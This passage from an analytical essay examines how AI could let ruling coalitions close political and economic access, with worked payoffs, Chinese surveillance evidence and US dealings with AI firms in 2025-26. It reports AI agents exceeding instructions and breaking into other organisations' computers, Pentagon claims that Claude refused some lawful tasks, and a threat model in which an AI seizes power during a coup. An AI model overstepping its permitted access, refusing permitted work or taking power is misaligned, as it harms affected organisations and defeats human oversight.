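In the earlier example, the coalition got 20 a year with access open. With access closed, it took 27 but spent 10 on coercion, which left 17. If AI cut the cost of coercion to 3, the coalition would get 24 with access closed, more than it gets with access open.

The result changes again if the attempt might fail. The table shows what the coalition can expect if failure leaves it with nothing.

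| Cost of coercion | No risk of failure | One attempt in ten fails | One attempt in five fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 24 | 21.6 | 19.2 |
| 0 | 27 | 24.3 | 21.6 |

If coercion costs 3 and closing access fails one time in five, the coalition expects 19.2 from closing, slightly less than it gets by leaving access open. At that cost, closing is the worse choice once the risk of failure exceeds about 17 percent. If the coalition has to pay for the coercion even when the attempt fails, it expects only 18.6. Even if coercion were free, a 26 percent risk of failure would be enough to deter the coalition.

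AI could reduce the risk of failure as well as the cost. Suppose one attempt in five fails when the coalition relies on people, and half of those failures happen because someone refuses an order. Replacing those people with AI would cut the risk to one in ten. The coalition's expected payoff is 19.2 if only the cost falls and 15.3 if only the risk falls, and neither is enough. If both fall, it rises to 21.6.

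Cheaper coercion also makes it more tempting for some of the coalition's ten equal members to drop the others. Suppose AI lets five of them hold power alone and share 24, so that each gets 4.8 instead of 2. Even if the attempt failed half the time and they then got nothing, each would average 2.4, which is still more than 2. The other members can foresee this, so generals and police chiefs have good reason to oppose systems that would make them dispensable.

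### Evidence from China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether AI helps an existing autocracy control unrest. It combines records of protests, public demands and threats in China since the early 2010s with data on government purchases from facial-recognition companies. The data include 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. One, signed in 2018 with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

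When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to the unrest.

It is harder to tell whether the systems worked, because police buy more of them where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make them look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely protests are and which the police can't control. Weather that favoured unrest had a smaller effect on protests in prefectures that had already bought more AI for their security agencies. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so it is less likely that the result arose just because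 prefectures with more AI were richer or better run.

Security agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police staff, and their forces shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is fairly direct evidence that AI can replace some of the people who might refuse orders. The change may also give those who remain more influence, since an analyst who deletes a list of suspects can protect more people than a constable who looks away.

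The study is weaker evidence about open access orders, because China was already a limited access order and its police do not answer to courts or voters who could stop them from using the systems this way. The measure of unrest relies on news reports, so if surveillance also discouraged reporting, the systems would look more effective than they were. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. They also studied facial recognition, which finds people but can't do an official's job.

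The results on exports may matter more to democracies. Companies became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. A government that later wanted to limit access might therefore be able to buy tools that autocracies had already paid to develop.

More recent accounts describe how governments use AI but not how much it reduces unrest. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites reports that one Chinese policing platform links identity cards to physical features and looks for behaviour that the authorities consider a sign of instability. Officials sometimes act on uncertain results from the platform. The paper also cites reports that Israel's military identifies people from checkpoint cameras and drone footage. Researchers would need to repeat the weather test with recent data to learn whether newer systems suppress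 protest better than older ones.

### The people AI had not replaced by 2026

In 2026, surveillance systems could identify protesters, but police officers still had to arrest them. Armed drones needed people to launch, supply and repair them, and usually to choose their targets. No government was known to have a robot force that could hold a capital city or guard thousands of prisoners. A coup would still have needed many willing people, though perhaps fewer informers and clerks than a generation earlier.

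Some AI developers have tried to build refusal into their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, instructs them not to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic itself asks. Its reasoning resembles that of Kulveit and colleagues. Seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, so people could hinder them by refusing, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to have the same effect. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, prohibit their use for persecution or mass surveillance.

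The companies that set these rules can change them, and Anthropic's constitution doesn't fully apply to some models the company trains for specialised uses. Anyone with a copy of a model can also retrain it to stop refusing. A government could therefore use a model without such rules, or train its own.

A model may also fail to recognise a seizure of power. It would probably refuse to plan the arrest of a parliament, but it might well have helped to draft Brüning's emergency decrees, which the German constitution allowed, or Hungary's exemption for a single media merger. Refusing every request of this kind would make a model useless to honest governments, but never refusing could let it help a government close off access gradually.

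### Could a plotter rely on AI?

Software improves faster than machinery, and robots must be built, charged and repaired. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that progress will be slower where it depends on expensive physical experiments, but predicts that AI will still greatly speed up industry. It suggests that a company with the most advanced technology could quickly build an automated army from scratch. This is probably the most speculative claim in the argument, because the company would need factories, metal and electricity on a scale that would be hard to hide.

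But a plotter may not need a robot army. Orbán's government enriched its allies without using soldiers, and Trump's orders led law firms to settle without them. A government that could watch its opponents closely might also need fewer loyal troops than past governments did.

Armed services are also divided, often deliberately. A president who controlled every drone in the air force would still face the army, the navy and, in the United States, thousands of separate police agencies. Automation could undermine this division without abolishing any of these forces. If they all used one company's model, the ten separate decisions in the earlier calculation could become one. Buying from several companies would restore some protection. If a plot needed systems from four independent suppliers, and each had a 90 percent chance of obeying, there would be a 66 percent chance that all four obeyed.

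Opponents of a coup, such as courts, journalists, opposition parties and loyal officers, could also use AI to trace unlawful orders and protect their computers. Katzke and Futerman argue that rival countries can keep up if capabilities improve gradually, because military advantage is relative. The same should be true of rivals within a country if they can get AI of similar quality. But equal access may not be enough against weapons such as drone swarms, which currently cost much less to use than to defend against. Courts and legislatures also work to fixed schedules, which a faster opponent could exploit.

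Finally, AI might not follow a plotter's orders reliably. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded their instructions. Unreliability is a bigger problem for a plotter than for an ordinary user, because a plotter can't rehearse the whole plan and one mistake could expose it. In the worked example, unreliable AI would lower the cost of coercion but raise the risk of failure. Developers may fix the problem, though. An agent that breaks into a computer its user told it to leave alone is also not showing the restraint that the Korean commander described, because it is exceeding its instructions rather than refusing them.

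A reader commenting on an online post of *AI-enabled coups* argued that an attempted coup would also make it easier for AI to seize power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. This risk might deter a cautious plotter. If it didn't, the public would be no better off, because soldiers and officials would have lost their ability to refuse whether the plotter or the AI ended up in control.

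## AI firms and compute owners as a possible dominant coalition

A government that used AI in place of soldiers, police and clerks would need fewer people to cooperate, but it would still need whoever supplied the AI. The suppliers are mostly private companies. Some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build models. Others own compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Google does both.

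In the framework of North and his co-authors, a group without an army can still belong to the dominant coalition, as can a trader with the sole right to trade across the border. To belong in the same way, AI companies would need lasting rents and an alliance with people who command force.

### Rents from chips and models

Few newcomers can afford to enter this business at full scale. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make between $720 billion and $740 billion in capital investments in 2026, Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. Together with Oracle, they owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. These shares are approximate because the data miss some chips.

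Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the parts of the supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's market share, multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four companies with equal shares score 2,500. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

| Market | Leading share | Index |
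|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

For AI chips themselves, Akimitsu gives only the largest supplier's share, about 86 percent. That share alone would contribute 7,396 points.

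Model developers get most of the public attention but face the most competition. TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands control the tightest bottlenecks, but they are unlikely members of an American ruling coalition. The concentration index also treats all companies as rivals, whereas members of a coalition cooperate. Five equal companies that together held 71 percent of compute would add only about 1,000 points to the index, yet they could shut out most newcomers if they agreed on whom to serve.

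It is less clear that the owners of compute are earning rents. In the first nine months of 2026, the four big spenders invested $496.7 billion, almost all of the $498 billion in cash that their operations produced, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Companies with secure rents don't usually have to spend this much to keep them, so the figures suggest that these companies are still competing. But they might instead be spending to secure a position that nobody could challenge later. Once construction slows, we could tell which it is by whether the price of computing falls towards its cost, as it would under competition.

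Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) warns that compute could become the "ultimate bottleneck". It argues that the big technology companies grew up on open internet standards, then closed their own systems once they were dominant, and are now doing the same with AI.

Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own or rented machines, which limits what the developers of closed models can charge. Brookings describes open-weight models as often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance, and cites research which found that closed models had about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue. On those figures, closed models earned about six times as much per unit of use as open ones. Some of that difference may be a fair price for better models, but some may be a rent from customers who find it expensive to switch.

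Akimitsu's data show a more open market. Chinese open-weight models had about 66 percent of usage in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers probably chose it because they like to shop around, so their usage is a poor guide to what large companies buy. Many developers also entered the market. Of the 164 frontier models that Akimitsu counted in 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones released 68.

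Open-weight models weaken the position of model developers more than that of compute owners, because a downloaded model still needs chips to run. Most leading developers also rent their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Google therefore supplies a direct competitor. If any part of the industry earns lasting economic rents, data centre owners seem more likely to do so than the developers of well-known models.

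### Early access by invitation

Developers sometimes give a new model to selected users before anyone else can have it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator it feared people would use to produce fake news. The company published a small version first and the full model about nine months later.

The safety reasons for limiting access are stronger for more capable models. A model that is good at finding flaws in software could help a hospital repair its systems or a criminal break into them, so it makes sense to let the hospital use it first. Caution also matters because a developer can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

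Early access of this kind is still a selective privilege. The developer chooses the users and can usually drop them, and a rejected company has little chance of persuading a court to intervene. Private companies often choose their customers, which does little harm when those they turn away can go elsewhere. The harm here therefore depends largely on how soon outsiders can build or download an equally good model. If open-weight models catch up in six months, a rejected company loses only that time, but if they take five years, the developer's choices could decide which companies survive, even in industries outside AI.

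Open access orders already license pilots and medicines without granting the licences as favours. AI developers could publish their conditions for access, give reasons for refusals, let an independent body hear appeals and set an end date for each restriction. Without such rules, a government with influence over the list of users could keep the best tools from its opponents' businesses and cite safety. Outsiders would struggle to prove that safety was a pretext, because it would often be a genuine reason for restricting access.

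### Allies with armed force

AI companies have no capacity for violence beyond their security guards, unless they use AI to build it in one of the ways described in the literature on AI-enabled coups. They supply armies and police forces, as many other manufacturers do, but under the framework they would belong to a dominant coalition only if a government came to depend on their support and protected their rents in return.

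AI firms and compute owners could become a dominant coalition if a few AI companies paid for most government spending, because the government would then depend less on the taxes of millions of workers.

### A state that lives on AI revenue

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine 2025) argues that governments build schools and protect property largely because educated people with secure property produce more and pay more tax. If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply, companies would stop hiring people, and governments would get their money from the companies instead. Schools would cost as much as before but no longer raise tax revenue, so governments would have less reason to fund them, and people without wages would have less power to demand them.

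Drago and Laine compare a government funded by AI to a rentier state, which lives on income from a natural resource instead of taxes on its people. Smith and Waldner note in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that many studies link oil wealth to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army.

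They also write that the curse would be taking hold if AI companies supplied about as large a share of government revenue as oil does in Norway (about 30 percent) or Saudi Arabia (75 percent). In the average rich country, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022.

Taxes on work would shrink if most income went to the owners of machines. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of national income that taxes on work can raise:

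(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to capital owners, and ε measures how much taxable work people give up when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and α is 40 percent, taxes on work can raise at most about 46 percent of national income. If α is 80 percent, the limit is about 18 percent. Governments in rich countries spend around half of national income, so in the second case they would have to get most of their revenue from other sources.

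Irwin and colleagues propose that governments tax the use of AI services where people buy them. This would help countries that use AI but host no AI companies. It would do less to restore citizens' influence, because if people lived on government payments, a tax on their spending would only return some of the government's own money.

### Where the oil comparison holds

The obvious objection is Norway, which relies on oil for nearly a third of its revenue yet is a rich and stable democracy with a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine attribute this to Norway having been a democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

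*Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013) offers a formal model of why the timing of resource revenue might matter. Limits on leaders' power can survive if they already exist when the revenue arrives, but leaders who don't face such limits by then have little reason to create them afterwards.

Norway's experience is encouraging for mature democracies, which would also get their AI revenue after establishing courts and elections. But Norway's government still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil and gas, and it needs Norwegians to teach, police the streets and defend the country. Its experience doesn't show whether old institutions would hold if a government stopped needing its people for almost everything.

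Autocracies also vary more than the simple version of the theory suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of about $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, whereas in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

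The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise because rulers spend more on their people when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can withdraw these concessions when the threat passes, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove the threat. If they are right, a government with strong AI would not be under the pressure that led Oman's rulers to spend on their people. Their reply relies on the same unproven claims about automated force as the argument that AI could replace soldiers.

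AI also differs from oil in who gets the money first. Ross, in *Politics of the resource curse*, cites a definition of the rentier state in which foreigners pay the rents, the state receives them directly and only a few people help produce them. AI might fit the last condition, but its revenue goes first to private companies, and many of their customers live in the country that taxes those companies. The government would have to get its share from companies that have lawyers and lobbyists and can invest elsewhere. It could become independent of its citizens but dependent on the companies, which would make the companies members of a dominant coalition.

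An AI model loses value as soon as a competitor releases a better one, whereas an oil field keeps its value even if the owner does nothing for a year. AI rents are therefore less secure than oil rents unless the government helps to keep competitors out.

Votes also matter more than this argument implies. Pensioners produce little and pay little tax on work, but politicians court them because they vote. Citizens who lost their economic importance would therefore not immediately lose their influence, as long as elections decided who governed. It is harder to say who would defend elections if a government tried to stop holding them. A general strike like the one that defeated the Kapp putsch would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' work.

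### Closing access when little output is lost

In the worked example, the coalition got 20 a year with access open and 17 with access closed, because closure cut output from 100 to 60. If AI could do most of what the excluded people used to do, output might fall only to 90. The coalition's 45 percent share of output would then be 40.5, and it would keep 30.5 after spending 10 on coercion.

| Output after closure | Coalition's 45 percent | Left after coercion | Risk of failure that makes closing unprofitable |
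|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 27 | 17 | Unprofitable even with no risk |
| 75 | 33.75 | 23.75 | Above 16 percent |
| 90 | 40.5 | 30.5 | Above 34 percent |

In this example, reducing the output loss matters more than making coercion cheaper. With output at 60, the coalition would get only 27 even if coercion were free. Even a coalition that had no robots and had to pay its police in the usual way would find the 30.5 tempting.

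People outside the coalition would have 49.5 instead of 80. The coalition would gain only 10.5 of the 30.5 they lose, and the other 20 would be used for coercion or lost through lower output.

The comparison should assume that an open economy would have the same AI. If AI raised output to 150 with access open, the coalition's fifth would be 30. If closure again cost a tenth of output, the coalition would get 45 percent of 135, or 60.75, and keep 50.75 after spending 10 on coercion. The coalition's incentive to close access depends on the fraction of output that relies on excluded people, however rich the country becomes.

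Closure might also slow growth, because outsiders found many of the companies that replace old ones. Suppose the open economy grew by 3 percent a year and the closed one by 1 percent, with coercion still costing 10. If the coalition initially received 20 under openness and 30.5 under closure, closure would give it more each year for about 25 years. Few rulers plan that far ahead. The coalition in the earlier example, which expected to fall behind within five years, had a much weaker incentive to close the economy.

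Nobody knows what the fraction would be in a real economy. It would have to count the ideas of people who never got to start a company. AI in a closed country could be good at existing jobs but poor at producing the ideas those people would have had. The benefit would go to whoever owned the compute, so a government that closed access without controlling the data centres might just make those owners richer.

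### What shareholders and citizens could lose

If AI companies earn much of a country's future income, people could protect themselves by owning shares in them, directly or through a public fund. But shares are legal claims, so their value depends on courts that will enforce them.

Suppose an AI company is worth 1,000 and has 100 shares. A retired teacher owns one, worth 10. If the company sells 25 new shares at 10 each, it has 250 more in cash and is worth 1,250. In ordinary dilution like this, the teacher's stake falls from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, but her share is still worth 10.

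Now suppose the government tells the company to sell those 25 shares to the president's friends for 2 each. The company is then worth 1,050, or 8.40 for each of its 125 shares. The teacher has lost 16 percent, and the friends have gained what she and the other shareholders lost. If the company made a similar sale every year, she would lose 58 percent in five years, although nobody had confiscated her shares. In an open access order she could sue the directors, but after a reversion the court might refuse to hear her, or her lawyer might decline the case.

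A firm's financing decisions aren't signs of a reversion if they affect every holder of the same kind of share equally, even if they look alarming. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion to help pay for AI. Both also stopped buying back their own shares in 2026. These decisions may turn out to be bad for shareholders, but the warning sign would be a price or payout that depended on who the shareholder was.

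A government could also target particular owners instead of the company. It might audit the capital gains of opposition donors, or freeze protesters' accounts while prosecutors investigated for years. It would not need to make owners register their assets first, as the Nazis did with Jewish owners, because brokers and tax offices already have records of who owns what.

A public AI fund would give everyone a claim on AI income, including people who could never afford shares. If it paid every adult 1,000 a month, losing the payment would hurt a person with no wage far more than losing a contract hurts a business. If the government stopped paying a few hundred protest organisers, millions of other recipients would see that they could lose their payments too.

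Whether the fund is safe depends on the same conditions that apply to a trucking licence. The payment is an impersonal right if every adult resident is legally entitled to it and a court will order the fund to pay, but it is a selective privilege if an official can suspend it for "disloyal" conduct, even if nearly everybody still receives it.

The fund could also be drained through the companies it holds shares in. Suppose it owns a tenth of an AI company that makes a profit of 100 a year, so its share is 10. The company's managers then sell computing time cheaply to a private firm owned by members of the coalition, which shifts 60 of the profit to that firm. The fund's share falls to 4, although every citizen's stake in the fund is unchanged.

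Norway's fund partly avoids this problem because it invests abroad, where Norwegian politicians cannot order companies to favour their friends. A country whose own AI companies earned most of the world's AI income would find this harder to do, because a fund that did not invest in those companies would miss the income it was meant to share.

### Who would have the upper hand

AI companies could form a coalition even though they compete fiercely, which is the most common objection to treating them as one. The richest Venetian families competed for trade and office and still voted to close the Great Council. Rivals can share an interest in keeping newcomers out, for example through safety rules that only large companies can afford to follow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that leading companies could file broad patents on an enormous scale or use temporary influence to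 shape national and international rules that would make their lead permanent.

AI may also reduce the number of rivals. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that when everyone can use AI to analyse the same information, the advantage goes to whoever has the most money to act on it. Investors might then pool their capital and hand control to a few people or AI systems. This is a prediction about markets that don't exist yet, and competition authorities could block many of the mergers that pooling would involve.

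Their dependence on governments is a stronger objection. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a connection to the grid, and Akimitsu reports that new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. Officials make many of the decisions involved. Governments also control the flow of chips and raw materials. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

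Governments can also take the companies over. A data centre can't move abroad, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that states racing each other in AI might nationalise the firms. Supporting the people in power might not protect the firms, just as it didn't protect the German steel companies from Göring.

A government that seized an AI company might lose its engineers, and investors would be slow to finance the next data centre. Both risks give the companies some bargaining power, but they would matter less if AI could do the engineers' work and the government already had enough compute for its own purposes.

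Under this framework, the companies would probably be the weaker partner, because the division of rents in a limited access order has to match the division of violence capacity. If companies have very large rents and no armed force, the people who command the force will probably demand a bigger share. The most likely result in a country such as the United States or China is a coalition led by the government, in which AI companies keep their position only while they are useful. The companies' own property would then also be a selective privilege, which gives their owners a selfish reason to defend impartial courts now. German employers had the same reason in 1932, but most of them did not see it.

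AI firms and compute owners would be in a stronger position if a government's police, tax office and army all ran on one supplier's systems and could not switch quickly. A government could prevent this by using several suppliers and keeping staff who can do the work without them, although both cost more in ordinary years.

The balance is different in countries that rent their AI from abroad. Most governments could not seize the data centres they depend on, and Chinese companies, the largest non-US group that Epoch AI singles out, own just over 5 percent of AI compute. A foreign supplier could threaten to cut off a small country's hospitals and ministries, and the supplier's own government could order the cutoff. The small country's voters could replace their leaders without changing the terms of access, because the people who set those terms would answer to another electorate or to none.

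## Deals between governments and AI firms in 2025 and 2026

If a government and its AI companies were forming a coalition, signs of it would appear in the terms of their dealings. Since 2025 the US government has bought part of a chipmaker, charged other chipmakers for permission to export, shut an AI developer out of defence work and signed a pact with six technology companies. The four questions that distinguish a trucking licence from a favour apply to all of these actions.

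### Intel's shares and Nvidia's licences

Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022 to pay companies to build chip factories in the United States. Companies applied for grants, which the Commerce Department paid out as construction progressed. Intel was still waiting for most of its money on 7 August 2025, when Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan visited the White House a few days later, and on 22 August the two sides announced that the government would take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel.

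The government got 433.3 million new Intel shares for $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion was grant money Intel had not yet received, and the rest came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. Intel had expected to get this money without issuing shares. It sold the shares at $20.47 each when the market price was $24.80, a discount worth about $1.9 billion. In return, the government gave up its claim to a share of the profits under earlier grants.

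The government's purchase of Intel shares at a discount resembles the sale of cheap shares to the president's friends in the earlier example, except that the buyer was the public. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that taxpayers should get something back for their money. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders agreed, while the Republican senator Rand Paul called the purchase a step towards socialism. Intel's share price rose by more than 5 percent that day. Investors may have thought government backing was worth more than the discount, although the whole market also rose.

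The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it has less formal control over Intel than over US Steel. It also got the right to buy another 5 percent cheaply if Intel sells most of its factory business. The shares are ordinary property, and a court would enforce the contract. But the government published no rule on when other chipmakers would have to give up shares to get their grants.

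The deal with Nvidia and AMD, which design AI chips, gave the companies less security. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the weaker AI chips they had designed for sale to China, which stopped the sales. In August it agreed to grant licences if the companies paid it 15 percent of their revenue from those chips in China. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated a lower rate.

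The administration argued that the chips were too old to threaten American security and that the public should share in the profits. Critics replied that a payment would not make dangerous chips safer, and that the government had no reason to restrict harmless ones. A payment also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

The charge was legally doubtful, because the constitution forbids taxes on exports and Congress has barred fees for export licence applications. But the companies with the clearest right to sue had agreed to pay, and preferred paying for a licence to having none. A company that refused to pay and lost its licence would also have struggled to challenge the decision in court, because Congress has exempted most export licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review. An unlawful condition can remain in force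 even in a country with independent courts if everyone it affects would rather accept it than sue.

The government seems to have received little money at first. Nvidia said later that August that the government had not yet published a regulation for the payments, and the company left sales of the chip to China out of its forecast. Chinese officials were also discouraging companies from buying the chip.

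The arrangement then moved closer to a general rule. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip if the government got 25 percent. A proclamation of 14 January 2026 imposed a 25 percent tariff on advanced chips, with broad exceptions for uses such as American data centres, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub*. Chips made in Taiwan could pass through the United States on their way to China, which would make them subject to the tariff. Unlike a private agreement, a tariff applies to any importer whose goods fit its terms. But the exporter still needs a licence, and officials decide each application.

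### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic sold its Claude models to the defence department on the condition that the department not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted AI suppliers to accept "all lawful uses". When Anthropic refused in February 2026, he and Trump accused it of endangering national security, and the department designated it a supply chain risk.

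Each side had a serious argument. Anthropic held that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. The Pentagon worried that Claude might refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the department. The court record described Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments and intercepted messages about violence.

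A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere, and this isn't considered a penalty. The designation went further by also barring other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. An aircraft maker, for example, could use Claude to design an airliner but not a fighter jet for the department.

The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts:

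- One statute deals with adversaries who might sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that Anthropic posed no meaningful threat of that kind and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported.
- The other covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under this law by two votes to one.

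The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But it held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, not to punish the company for its opinions. Trump had nominated both judges in the majority. An earlier Republican president had nominated the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

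Lin's order remained in force after the appeals court's ruling, and the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review. The department had other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

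The dispute also bears on whether AI could refuse to help a government close access. The ruling lets the department drop a supplier whose model is built to refuse certain tasks, at least when the department considers those tasks lawful. In South Korea, an officer at the scene judged an order illegal. Under the ruling, a company that wanted to preserve a similar check would risk losing its defence work if officials disagreed with it about the law.

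However, there is a good democratic argument for the department's position. Voters can remove a president but not the managers of an AI company, and an army that depended on one supplier would give those managers a veto over lawful operations. Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons depend on which company the department buys from unless Congress writes them into law, which would bind the department and every supplier.

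### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on the safety of advanced AI models. The companies promise internal controls, including some to stop AI systems from accidentally hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent auditor checks them again, and a committee of independent directors receives reports from both.

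No court can enforce the accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies "have to self-police". On the same day, he promised never to stifle the technology. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion". Some of the companies were already taking the steps in the accord. The critics quoted in the article object less to those steps than to relying on companies to police their own work.

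The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, and the text allows the steps to be made law later. This may matter more than the promises, because six companies could end up shaping rules that bind their competitors. If the controls and audits cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), they would equal 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 40 percent for one that brings in $50 million.

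So far the accord has not given its signatories exclusive privileges. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The published terms give signatories no licence, contract or protection from the law.

On 4 October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members also include Emil Michael, the defence department's chief technology officer, and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

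The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on risks but did not discuss new laws or rules. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael, a senior official of the department that had excluded Anthropic, is building the reporting system, so Anthropic would report its failures to him.

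The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should also have met by then. The companies could still miss these dates without breaking any law.

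A related scheme is harder to assess because its text is not public. In June Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. They finished it by 1 August, but the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the text, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. A company that had not been briefed would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the government to release the framework so that Congress could use it in writing legislation. Officials may have security reasons for keeping some tests secret, but those reasons wouldn't justify withholding the conditions for taking part.

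### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Signing the accord did not protect companies from investigation. The day after the ceremony, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and two weeks later it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing material and privacy policies, and plans to send demands to other AI companies later.

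The inquiry relies on a general law that forbids any business from deceiving its customers or treating them unfairly. Both companies had also admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, so the commission had ordinary reasons to investigate them first. If the companies refuse to hand over documents, the commission has to ask a judge to order them to do so.

The doubts concern who directs the commission. Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and Ferguson now sits on a task force that reports to the president while his agency investigates companies that deal with that task force. Nobody has shown that he has dropped an inquiry because a company pleased the White House, but he could, and outsiders would struggle to learn why.

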